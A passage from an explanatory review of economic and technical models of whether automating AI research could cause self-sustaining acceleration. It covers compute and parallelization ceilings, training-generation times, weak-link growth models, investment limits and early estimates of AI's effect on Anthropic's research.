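Among teams with ordinary labour, the three results are close enough that a noisy trial might not distinguish them. The difference would be much clearer among teams with more labour. If those teams gained far more from extra compute than teams with ordinary labour did, compute would be a bottleneck.

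The same developer could test whether experiments must get larger as frontier models do. It could give two groups of teams the same total compute, let only one group run large experiments, and see whose improvements still worked in the next big training run. Repeating this as the models grew would show whether small experiments were becoming less informative.

Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials, and researchers outside the big companies can run smaller ones. *RSIGym* (2026) is a test environment that gives an AI research agent a budget for generating data, training models and evaluating them, and stops its work when the budget runs out. Experimenters can change the budget and keep everything else the same. Such trials are cheap, but they use small models and today's agents, which may waste compute that a better researcher would use well.

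A trial inside a developer would be difficult because teams share code and findings, so an improvement found by a team with plenty of compute would soon help the others. Teams might also need months to learn how to use ten times as much AI labour, so a short trial could make compute look like a tighter bottleneck than it is.

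## How many AI researchers can usefully work at once, and how fast can one model follow another?

Even a laboratory with plenty of chips for experiments might not have useful work for all the AI researchers it could run. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run about 20 million, while leading AI companies currently employ thousands of human researchers. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and the estimate assumes that one researcher's daily work takes 500,000 tokens, which is about what models produced in runs of up to eight hours on one benchmark of AI research tasks. It also assumes that expert-level systems will need about as much compute to run as today's. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower.

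Under Jones's law, with a lambda of 0.5, a company that went from 2,000 researchers to 20 million would make discoveries 100 times as fast. Each further doubling would raise the pace by 41%, however many researchers the company already had. The law also assumes that every discovery improves the AI workforce immediately. Two papers from 2026 question these assumptions.

### Why a larger team can run out of useful work

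Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a second research team adds almost nothing if it repeats the first one's work, whereas a second identical factory doubles output. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results.

His example is a robot factory whose engineers want to make robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to identify possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but until somebody builds one, adding engineers can't eliminate the waiting.

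Trammell therefore replaces research effort in the standard model with

usable effort = min(E, P)

where E is the raw research effort available and P is the most effort that people or AI systems can divide up and coordinate with current methods. He calls those methods parallelization technology, and gives Anthropic's work on teams of AI agents as an example.

Unlimited chips would not remove this ceiling, because a laboratory still couldn't try every possible model and keep the best one. Even if each parameter could take only two values, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, far too many to store or test.

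Part of the problem is that some steps have to wait for others. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) traces this point to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, and applies it to people working with AI. If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, no number of workers can finish it more than ten times as fast as one worker could. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) lists physical simulation and sequential decision-making among the problems that have steps that must happen in sequence.

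Training runs also depend on earlier results, since each adjustment to a model builds on the previous one. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*, calculates that one Microsoft data centre could complete around 70 runs of that size in the 90 to 100 days that the original GPT-4 took. This capacity is much more useful to a researcher with 70 separate ideas to test than to one who needs the result of the first run to design the second.

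Coordination also gets harder as the number of researchers grows. Ten researchers form 45 pairs who might need to talk, while a million form about 500 billion. A laboratory wouldn't have every pair talk, but its researchers would still need to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and decide which directions deserve more effort.

### Why r above 1 is no longer enough

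Progress after full automation now depends on how quickly the ceiling P rises. Trammell describes three cases. If P rises at least as fast as research effort, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly than research effort but still fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of ideas, progress accelerates, but less quickly. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without causing it to keep accelerating.

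A simplified version shows where the boundaries lie. Suppose that raw effort E rises in proportion to A, as before, while P rises as A^p. Once E has passed P, Jones's law gives

growth rate of A ∝ P^lambda / A^beta ∝ A^(p × lambda − beta)

so progress accelerates only if r exceeds 1/p. The table uses a lambda of 1 and a beta of 0.72, which give an r of about 1.39, and assumes that the ceiling limits research from the start. The first doubling takes 4.5 months in every row.

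| p | How fast the ceiling rises | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Months until the pace is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | As fast as research effort | 82% | 23 |
| 0.85 | More slowly, but fast enough for acceleration | 91% | 47 |
| 0.72 | Just fast enough for steady growth | 100% | Never |
| 0.5 | Too slowly for steady growth | 116% | Never |

All four rows have the same r. In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out self-sustaining acceleration, but an r above 1 only makes it possible. To tell whether it happens, we also need to know p.

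We can learn very little about p from past data. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of coordinating them. If so, P was rarely the smaller of the two, and historical estimates of r come from periods when the ceiling rarely mattered, so they can't show what happens when the workforce grows 10,000-fold.

The initial limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once also matters, and Trammell expects automation to raise it. Copies of an AI system can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. This could produce a large one-time increase in the limit.

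Such a jump could let progress accelerate a lot before the ceiling had any effect. If a newly automated laboratory could coordinate 1,000 times as many AI researchers as it had, but p was only 0.5, as in the last row, the workforce would not reach the ceiling until A had risen a million-fold. That would take about two years, and progress would by then be nearly 50 times as fast as at the start. But if the laboratory's chips could already run far more researchers than it could coordinate, the ceiling would limit it from the first day. Nobody has measured which situation is closer to the truth.

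Trammell also lists ways automation could speed up research without adding researchers. Individual AI systems might develop better judgement about what to try. They presumably wouldn't leave to found competing companies, and some growth models imply that their staying would greatly help technological development. They might also come to think in more varied ways. At present, copies of one model share its biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects further training eventually to make AI teams more diverse than human ones. None of these effects depends on the size of the workforce, so the ceiling on usable effort need not limit them in the same way.

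### Testing the ceiling with teams of agents

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, cheaper to train. If 100 agents made much more progress than ten, but 1,000 did hardly better than 100, the ceiling on how many agents could usefully work on that problem would be somewhere in the hundreds. Experimenters could then improve the agents' coordination tools and see how far the ceiling moved.

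The fixed period helps separate the effect of crowding from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. Experimenters would also have to give the larger groups proportionally more compute, or they could mistake a shortage of compute for an effect of crowding.

Today's agents may be a poor guide to later ones, so the trend over several generations would be more informative than any single result. It would show whether the maximum number of agents that can usefully work at once is keeping up with the number developers can run.

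Trammell's paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, also suggests using the history of improvements to NanoGPT as evidence. If most of the improvements work independently of each other, many teams could have found them at the same time. If each one is useful only after the ones before it, researchers probably had to find them in order, and a larger workforce would have saved less time.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

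Ord questions how the standard model treats time. In the equation of Aghion and colleagues, any growth that stays faster than exponential leads to a finite-time singularity. Recent work often treats such growth and a singularity as equivalent. For example, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that self-sustaining acceleration and a singularity occur under the same conditions in that paper's model. Ord shows that this equivalence follows from the equation's particular form.

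He starts with a more general equation, dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. At level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A0 to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A0 to ∞

If the integral is finite, A reaches infinity at time t*. For f(A) = A^(1 + phi) with a positive phi, t* equals 1/(phi × A0^phi), the date given earlier for the singularity. If the integral is infinite, there is no singularity.

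Ord's counterexample is f(A) = A log(A). The growth rate is then log(A), which rises with A, so growth is faster than exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is infinite, so A stays finite at every date. The logarithm of A grows exponentially, which means that A squares itself at regular intervals, going from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million.

This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose with the logarithm of A, because researchers learn a little from each other's work. Ord accepts that this is a narrow possibility. If researchers duplicated each other's work or ideas got harder to find, growth could easily fall back below this range. The counterexample shows that growth can accelerate without ending in a singularity, but it isn't by itself a good reason to expect that it will. Ord's stronger argument concerns delays.

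### Why the length of a generation matters

AI systems that help to build their successors improve in steps, and each step could take months. Feedback between a microphone and a nearby speaker also grows in steps, because the sound has to travel back to the microphone before the system can amplify it again. At a distance of 30 metres, each of those steps lasts about a tenth of a second.

Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time. He models each trip as

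next A = current A + f(current A)

Suppose that A starts at 2 and each generation adds f(A) = A². Successive generations reach 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. If each generation takes three months, A rises more than 1.6 million-fold in a year. The continuous version of the same equation would reach infinity in six weeks. The version with steps never does if the generation time is fixed, however large the gains are, because only a finite number of generations fit before any date and each one adds a finite amount.

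A singularity therefore requires generations to shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all fit within two years. A slower decline may not be enough, because generations of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on have a total that grows without limit. The only other requirement is that A rises without limit. The gains in A don't have to grow, and adding 1 in each generation would be enough.

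Doubling times can be misleading here, because they can shrink towards zero without a singularity. This happens to the doubling time of A if every generation takes three months but the gains keep growing. Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the next. If that pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in a year and keep accelerating, but it would never reach infinity. A few measurements of accelerating progress can't distinguish this kind of growth from the approach to a singularity, because the difference depends on what happens much later.

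### Solomonoff's four years, with and without a floor

Ord illustrates the effect of shorter generations with a 1985 example by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems take over all the research that makes them faster. Once computers are twice as fast, the AI researchers also work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

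Now suppose no generation can take less than three months. That is roughly the length of a long training run, although new chips take much longer to design and manufacture.

| Doubling | Months taken, no floor | Month completed | Months taken, three-month floor | Month completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 2nd | 12 | 36 | 12 | 36 |
| 3rd | 6 | 42 | 6 | 42 |
| 4th | 3 | 45 | 3 | 45 |
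| 5th | 1.5 | 46.5 | 3 | 48 |
| 6th | 0.75 | 47.25 | 3 | 51 |
| 7th | 0.375 | 47.6 | 3 | 54 |

The two versions are identical for the first 45 months. At month 48, computer speed reaches infinity in the first version and 32 times its starting level in the second. From then on, speed in the second version grows exponentially, doubling every three months instead of every two years. By the end of the sixth year, computers would be about 8,000 times as fast as at the start, compared with eight times at the original pace.

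Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum generation length, and finds it plausible that an acceleration would give way to steady growth at a much higher, machine-driven rate. This is a good argument against a literal singularity. It is much less useful for predicting the speed-up beforehand, which depends on how short that minimum is and how much each generation gains. If the gains also grew with each generation, growth could stay faster than exponential even with generations of a fixed length.

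The same is true of Trammell's ceiling. Ord's and Trammell's criticisms both weaken the case for a singularity, and Trammell's also weakens the case for any self-sustaining acceleration, but neither rules out a very large speed-up, as Ord himself points out. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate.

### Can developers shorten a generation?

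A training run could take less than three months, but developers have been making their runs longer. Epoch AI finds that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and expects the trend to reach its economic limit of about nine months by around 2027. A longer run lets a company use more computation to train a model on the same chips. But the company waits longer for the result, and if methods were improving every few weeks, a nine-month run could be out of date before it finished.

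A model can't contribute to its successor until it is good enough to use. To shorten the loop, a company therefore has to reduce the time between starting a model and putting it to work. Starting a new run every week would let it release a new model every week, but wouldn't reduce that time.

Developers can do this by using better algorithms to shorten training instead of making the model more capable. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, estimates how much this slows acceleration. Davidson's central guess is that software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. To keep training from falling behind, the developer has to use a sixth doubling to halve the length of its runs, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In the worked example by Chan and colleagues, the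 pace doubles after only about 2.6 doublings, so by the same reasoning acceleration takes nearly 40% longer.

This assumes that training runs get shorter gradually as progress speeds up. If full automation came suddenly, while runs were still long, the delay would be greater. Davidson also made a simple spreadsheet model of this case, in which the developer divides its compute between finding better algorithms and continually retraining its AI. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinity.

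| Efficiency doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining roughly doubles or triples the time in every row, but it never stops the acceleration. Davidson calls the work a rough note and its conclusions tentative. In the spreadsheet, training also improves the AI continuously, with no minimum generation time, so Ord's objection applies to the final stretch before infinity. The delays are more useful for comparing long and short training runs than for forecasting.

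A developer could also keep improving a model it already has. Forethought lists better prompts, better use of tools, more efficient ways of running the model and perhaps fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). Chan and colleagues also mention repeated rounds of later training as a possible way to avoid long training runs, but they think it's unclear how far this could go.

The fastest of these loops probably have the least room for improvement. Ord notes that an agent might redesign its own scaffolding in seconds, but expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, and the large gap between GPT-4o and o1 suggests that it can produce much larger gains.

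That gap may have been unusually large, because o1 was one of the first models to receive this kind of training. Later rounds might bring smaller gains, or they might need new training environments that take time to build. But if developers could keep getting large gains from models they had already pretrained, the shortest possible generation would depend on how long those rounds take. In Solomonoff's example, lowering that minimum from three months to one would raise the final pace from eight to 24 times the original.

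## What changes when some tasks stay human and the wider economy is included?

Most of the calculations so far assume that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Real laboratories still need people for part of the work, which makes a runaway loop less likely. But they also buy more chips every year with money from the rest of the economy, and this makes a runaway loop more likely.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model both effects together. They ask how much work AI would have to take over, and where, for growth to become explosive (faster than exponential). On their central estimates, 13% of the work in every part of the economy would be enough. That figure relies on an assumption about human work that other growth economists dispute.

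### Two feedback loops

In the model, a technological loop connects different fields of research. Better software makes AI researchers more productive, and those researchers can work on chips as well as software. Better chips then run more AI researchers. A field can therefore contribute to an explosion even if its own returns are too low to sustain one.

In the economic loop, AI workers help to produce goods and services, and companies spend part of the extra income on chips, which run more AI workers. Before AI, investment had diminishing returns because new machines and buildings still needed people to work with them. Chips that run AI workers supply some of that labour.

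A simplified version of the model shows how the loops combine. Let f be the share of a sector's human tasks that AI takes over, and suppose AI labour rises by 1%.

- In software research, effort rises by f(software) percent. With an r of 1, software efficiency eventually rises by the same percentage.
- In chip research, effort rises by f(hardware) percent. With an r of 5, the historical figure for Moore's Law, chips improve by five times that percentage.
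- Research in the rest of the economy has an r of about 0.32. Better technology raises output, and companies reinvest part of the gain in ordinary machines and buildings, which raises output again. If workers receive about 60% of all income, the total effect is 0.32/0.6, or 0.53, times f(general research).
- AI also helps to produce goods and services directly. After the same reinvestment, this raises output by f(output) percent.

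The amount of AI labour depends on the efficiency of the software, the quality of the chips and the money spent on them. If spending on chips rises in line with output, the four effects add up, and growth is explosive when the original 1% brings back more than 1%:

f(software) + 5 × f(hardware) + 0.53 × f(general research) + f(output) > 1

| Where AI takes over tasks | Share of tasks needed for explosive growth |
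|---|---|
| All four sectors equally | 13% |
| Software and hardware research only | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Everywhere except hardware research | 40% |
| Software research only | About 100% |
| Software research only, if its r is 1.5 | 67% |

The last two rows show how much the results depend on r for software, and both 1 and 1.5 are within the range of published estimates.

Hardware accounts for two-thirds of the total when AI takes over tasks equally everywhere, so the 13% threshold depends heavily on hardware's r being 5. That value of 5 is for transistor density, not for how much computing a dollar buys. If the right r were 2.5, the threshold would rise to 20%.

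Growth would also speed up well before the threshold. Davidson and colleagues calculate that 8% automation in every sector would double the economy's long-run growth rate. If the sum in the formula is 0.5, an initial boost leads to a second boost half as large, then a third a quarter as large, and so on, until the total effect is twice the original boost. If the sum is 0.9, the total is ten times the original. So a few extra percentage points of automation matter far more near the threshold than at the start.

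### A singularity within six years

In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else, and output becomes infinite within six years. They set the starting pace to match recent trends in AI progress and call this calibration illustrative and back-of-the-envelope.

In the formula, software contributes 1 to the sum, hardware contributes 0.25, and the other two sectors add about 0.08, for a total of 1.33. The modest automation outside software takes the economy over the threshold of 1. It also leaves some room for error, since the r for software could fall to about 0.67 before the sum dropped to 1.

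The formula determines whether growth explodes, but not when. Davidson and colleagues note that an economy only just above the threshold may take many decades to reach the singularity. The period in the simulation is short partly because AI starts out improving much faster than anything else in the economy.

The simulation also leaves out every bottleneck. Its software coefficient of 1 implies that a shortage of chips for experiments doesn't slow the AI researchers down, and it assumes that the 5% automation elsewhere keeps raising output however scarce human workers become. The 13% result also depends on the second assumption.

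### When abundant work cannot replace scarce work

Davidson and colleagues assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, sigma, is 1, so enough AI work can always make up for a shortage of human work.

Suppose AI takes over tasks that account for 13% of costs. With a sigma of 1, a thousandfold increase in AI labour raises output 2.5-fold, a millionfold increase raises it sixfold, and output has no upper limit. With a sigma of 0.3, no amount of AI labour can raise output by more than about 6%, because the tasks that make up the other 87% of costs still have to be done at the old pace.

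Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a sigma of 0.3. They call scarce tasks "weak links", since a chain is only as strong as its weakest one. If a group of tasks earns a share s of national income and machines become infinitely productive at all of them, total output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(sigma / (1 − sigma))

They apply this to software, about 2% of the American economy, and to all cognitive work a person could do remotely, which they put at about a third.

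| Sigma | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 240% |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

These are one-time gains that exclude any inventions the extra cognitive work might produce. But they show that the 13% threshold depends heavily on sigma being exactly 1. Even with sigma at 0.75, infinitely productive cognitive labour would make the economy only 3.4 times as large.

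### The evidence for weak links

Jones and Tonetti base their value of sigma on studies of how easily companies replace workers with machines. The preferred value in one review is 0.3, and more recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. In those studies, companies can automate new tasks as prices change, so Jones and Tonetti treat the estimates as upper limits on sigma for a fixed set of tasks.

They also cite the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computing equipment. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even though computing power kept growing enormously. With a sigma of 1, the share of income going to a fixed set of tasks would stay constant. The decline suggests that computing got cheaper faster than companies found new uses for it.

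The longer history is even harder to reconcile with a sigma of 1. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If every task had the same weight and sigma were 1, the share of income going to machines and other capital should have risen by about as much, but it rose only from 35% to 42%.

This comparison depends on the accuracy of the task counts. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far companies had automated each one in different years. They call this measurement "heroic". From these estimates, they find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If automation had proceeded at only half the estimated rate, that minimum would fall to 0.1 points, and the data would no longer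 show that machines had improved much faster.

With their central numbers, at least 87% of productivity growth since 1950 would have disappeared if companies had automated no more tasks after that year. Improving machines at the tasks they already did would have brought little growth, because the tasks still done by humans would have limited total output. So weak links make it less valuable to improve machines at what they already do, and more valuable to extend them to new tasks.

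### An explosion that takes decades

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti built a less detailed model with both loops that Davidson and colleagues describe. Ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They ran the model once with machines improving at the rate they have across American business, and once with all machines improving as quickly as those in the computer industry.

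On the business-wide trend, annual growth rises from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without acceleration. On the computer-industry trend, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless there are essential tasks that machines can never do.

The paper is preliminary, and its numbers have already changed. In a newer run, presented in Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), growth on the computer-industry trend reaches 13% by 2040.

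The slow path is less reassuring than it looks. Whether growth explodes in the model depends on a single number:

Phi = r × (h + m × s / (1 − s))

Here r is about 1/3, its historical value for the whole economy. A 1 percent increase in ideas makes people h percent better at their tasks and machines m percent better at theirs, and s is the share of income that goes to machines. The factor s/(1 − s) accounts for higher output paying for more machines. With h at 0.5, m at 4.13 and s at about 0.36, Phi is roughly 0.95. With the computer industry's m of 9.96, Phi is about 2.

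Growth explodes if Phi exceeds 1, and the cautious version of the model falls only 5% short. Raising m by less than a tenth would push it past 1. Even without an explosion, growth in the cautious version approaches 19% a year, though this takes a very long time. Jones and Tonetti therefore disagree with Davidson and colleagues much less about whether the feedback is strong enough than about how long its effects would take.

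Part of that disagreement comes from assumptions unrelated to sigma. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas, which doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas. Their loop therefore starts at the pace of the whole economy, which grows by a few percent a year, while the software loop starts with efficiency growing severalfold a year. Coey also objects that new ideas in the model improve machines at every task according to a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would have strong reasons to aim their research at the tasks holding them back.

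### Weak links inside research

A laboratory might have fewer weak links than an economy, because its work doesn't include caring for patients or wiring buildings. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) applies the same reasoning to research projects. Each project consists of many tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and its leaders divide a fixed budget between the two to make progress as fast as possible.

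His main examples use a sigma of 0.5 and assume that machines take a third of research spending, roughly their share in official statistics. If machines became infinitely good at everything they already do, research would go 2.25 times as fast. In another example, he assumes that half of the machine spending goes on equipment that AI might not improve, such as microscopes and particle accelerators, which lowers the limit to 1.44 times.

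These limits are higher than the formula for the whole economy would give, because when machine tasks cost almost nothing, a laboratory can spend the savings on hiring more people for the remaining tasks. The whole economy can't do this because it has a limited number of workers.

Taking over human tasks brings much larger gains than improving the machines at their old ones. In the same model, the greatest possible speed-up is

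(2/3 × share of today's human tasks that people still do)^(−2)

| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |
| 99% | 22,500 times |

To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to take over slightly more than half of the tasks humans do, however capable it was. If it took over 60% of them, machines would also have to become about 100 times as productive as they are now. At 80%, they would have to become about ten times as productive. Benjamin Jones therefore concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than doing a few of them extremely well.

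The evidence for a sigma near 0.5 comes mostly from a study of research teams across hundreds of scientific and technical fields. It compared teams made up of different people, so it is only indirect evidence about what happens when machines join a team. A simpler argument comes from an economist whose computer takes a minute to do a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate.

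How much this limits AI research depends on whether any human tasks remain. Benjamin Jones accepts that progress might speed up enormously in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as software design. If AI took over every task in software research, no human weak link would remain, and the elasticity of substitution between human and AI tasks (sigma) would no longer matter. If it took over 99% of them, the limit set by the remaining human tasks would be so high that a shortage of chips or good ideas would probably constrain progress first.

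Weak links therefore undermine the claim that 13% automation everywhere is enough much more than they undermine the claim about fully automated software research. They also affect the six-year simulation. With a sigma of 0.3, unlimited AI labour in 5% of an economy's tasks can raise output by only about 2%. Without a continuing contribution from outside software, software progress with an r of 1 would stay on the threshold and continue at a steady rate.

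The speed-ups Benjamin Jones describes are initial jumps, and progress could slow again as ideas get harder to find. A discovery also makes no one richer until the rest of the economy uses it. Jones warns of a "double bottleneck", first within each kind of research and then among the industries that use the results.

### Can automation outrun the drag?

Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks matter and would weaken the feedback as the number of AI workers grew. But they reply that the set of automated tasks can grow too. If AI takes over new tasks fast enough, growth can still explode.

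Jones and Tonetti's model shows how fast that has to be. When human tasks limit output and income shares are stable, income per person grows at

growth of human productivity + x / (1 − sigma)

where x is the rate at which the remaining human tasks disappear. When half of those tasks go, the same workers can put twice as much effort into each of the rest. There are also fewer scarce tasks to hold back the abundant ones. With a sigma of 0.3, the two effects together raise output about 2.7-fold.

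In American business, x, the rate at which the remaining human tasks are automated, has been around 1.7% a year. If people get 0.5% better at their own tasks each year, 10% growth would require x to be between 6% and 7%. 30% growth would require about 21%, which means halving the remaining human tasks roughly every three years and four months.

A high but constant x still gives only exponential growth. Explosive growth requires x to keep rising, so each round of progress must help machines take over a larger fraction of the remaining tasks than the round before. This is a demanding condition if the last tasks are the hardest. But it doesn't require AI labour to replace human labour easily at any one moment, an assumption that the evidence on sigma counts against.

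Machines might never be able to do some tasks. If they became infinitely good at 95% of tasks but could never do the other 5%, output would immediately rise to at most about 3.6 times today's level, according to Jones and Tonetti's formula. After that, growth would fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work. Jones and Tonetti doubt that machines will take over jobs such as running a kindergarten classroom within the next several decades.

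Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) disputes their timing and expects general-purpose robots by around 2030. It also points out that the remaining weak links may be things other than human labour, such as energy. The effect on the AI feedback loop depends on whether people remain essential to AI research, chip production and data centre construction. An economy could have many human kindergarten teachers without slowing that loop, although its total output would grow more slowly.

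Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, is designed to predict the pace of automation rather than take it as given. Investment funds chips and better software, which together raise effective compute. Effective compute determines what share of tasks AI can do, and automation raises output, which funds the next round of investment. Users can change the assumptions and compare the results.

This makes GATE convenient for testing whether automation would outpace the drag, but the result depends on how much effective compute each additional task requires. Nobody has good data on that, particularly for the last tasks to be automated. GATE also assumes that investors foresee the gains from automation, so spending in the model tends to be far larger and come far sooner than real companies have chosen.

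### How long can spending on chips keep growing?

Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. This growth doesn't by itself show that the economic loop is already running, because in their condition spending on chips rises as a result of AI raising output. So far, companies have mostly been devoting a larger share of existing income to chips, and that share can't rise forever.

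The five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and were forecast to spend about twice as much in 2026 (Wachter and Wachter, 2026, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*). Three more doublings would bring the total to about $6 trillion a year, roughly a fifth of an American economy of about $30 trillion. Jones and Tonetti use that same share for all investment, including houses, factories and roads.

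The comparison is rough because these companies also invest abroad and some of their spending is unrelated to AI. But if their spending kept doubling for a few more years, it would approach a limit. After that, it could grow only as fast as the economy, or the world economy if investors elsewhere joined in. Compute would still grow faster than spending as long as chips kept improving.

A slowdown could come earlier if the companies don't earn back their investment. Wachter and Wachter argue that the five companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in proportion to the investment. Losing access to funding would matter for AI research even if the software loop needed no extra chips, because a company might have to sell or rent out the chips it already has.

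The limit would matter much less if AI raised output quickly. In an economy growing at 20% a year, spending on chips could also grow at 20% a year without taking a larger share of output. So it depends on how much AI adds to output whether the economic loop can take over from today's rising share of spending. Economists have begun to measure that contribution.

### What companies report so far

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the companies used AI, but nine in ten executives reported that it had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

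The same executives expected more from the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, while cutting employment by 0.7%. Their productivity forecast works out to a little under half a percentage point of extra growth a year. That is between two forecasts by economists for the coming decade that Jones and Tonetti cite, one of less than 0.1 points a year and the other of 0.7.

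None of these figures suggests that AI is close to boosting the wider economy enough to fund AI's own expansion. Even an extra 0.7 percentage points a year would be tiny compared with the growth in spending on chips.

The survey is a limited guide to what comes next. The executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, before much more capable models came out later in 2026. Their answers are also estimates, and managers can find it hard to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed in three years. Government statistics don't yet settle the matter because economists have no standard way of connecting advances in AI to the national accounts, as Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues find.

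Weak links would also lead us to expect small effects across the economy at this stage, even if growth later sped up a great deal. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the business-wide trend, the paths to explosive growth and to stagnation are indistinguishable for the first 75 years. The survey covers companies that use AI, very few of which develop it. A company that builds AI systems could be getting much larger gains in its own research even if the average employer notices none.

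## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI is probably already speeding up its own development at Anthropic, one of the leading developers. Anthropic's models have been improving at roughly twice their earlier pace, and AI seems to be responsible for a good part of the increase. But this doesn't mean the acceleration is self-sustaining, because AI could double the speed of research without making it keep getting faster.

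Cunningham and colleagues devised a test to tell these cases apart. In September 2026, they tentatively concluded that the feedback was getting stronger but was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

### Multiplying three elasticities

The test follows one trip round the feedback loop while human labour and compute stay fixed. Progress keeps accelerating if

r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

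where each response is an elasticity. Suppose the three numbers are 1, 0.1 and 5. A 1% boost to research effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by 1% and capability by 5%, which adds another 0.5% to research effort. The product is 0.5, so the loop doubles the original boost and then fades out.

Cunningham and colleagues use an r of 1 and take the Epoch Capabilities Index's slope of 6.5 as the last elasticity. On that scale, the middle elasticity is the proportional gain in research effort from one extra index point, and it has to exceed 1/(1 × 6.5), or about 15%.

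Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. So under this test, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, they went back to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent, Claude Code. There was no conclusive evidence at the time that AI made engineers more productive, and a trial by Joel Becker and colleagues that year even found a negative effect. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet. Meanwhile, Anthropic staff surveyed for the release of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is

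ln(4) / 16 = 0.087

or about 9% a point. The product of the three elasticities is then 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

### How firm is "not yet"?

The first row of this table is the published calibration. The other rows are new calculations that use the same formula and assume that research effort triples each year.

| Growth of algorithmic efficiency per year | Productivity gain over 16 points | Gain needed per point | Observed gain per point | Product |
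|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4-fold | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | 4-fold | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |
| 3-fold | 2-fold | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
| 10-fold | 2-fold | 7% | 4% | 0.59 |

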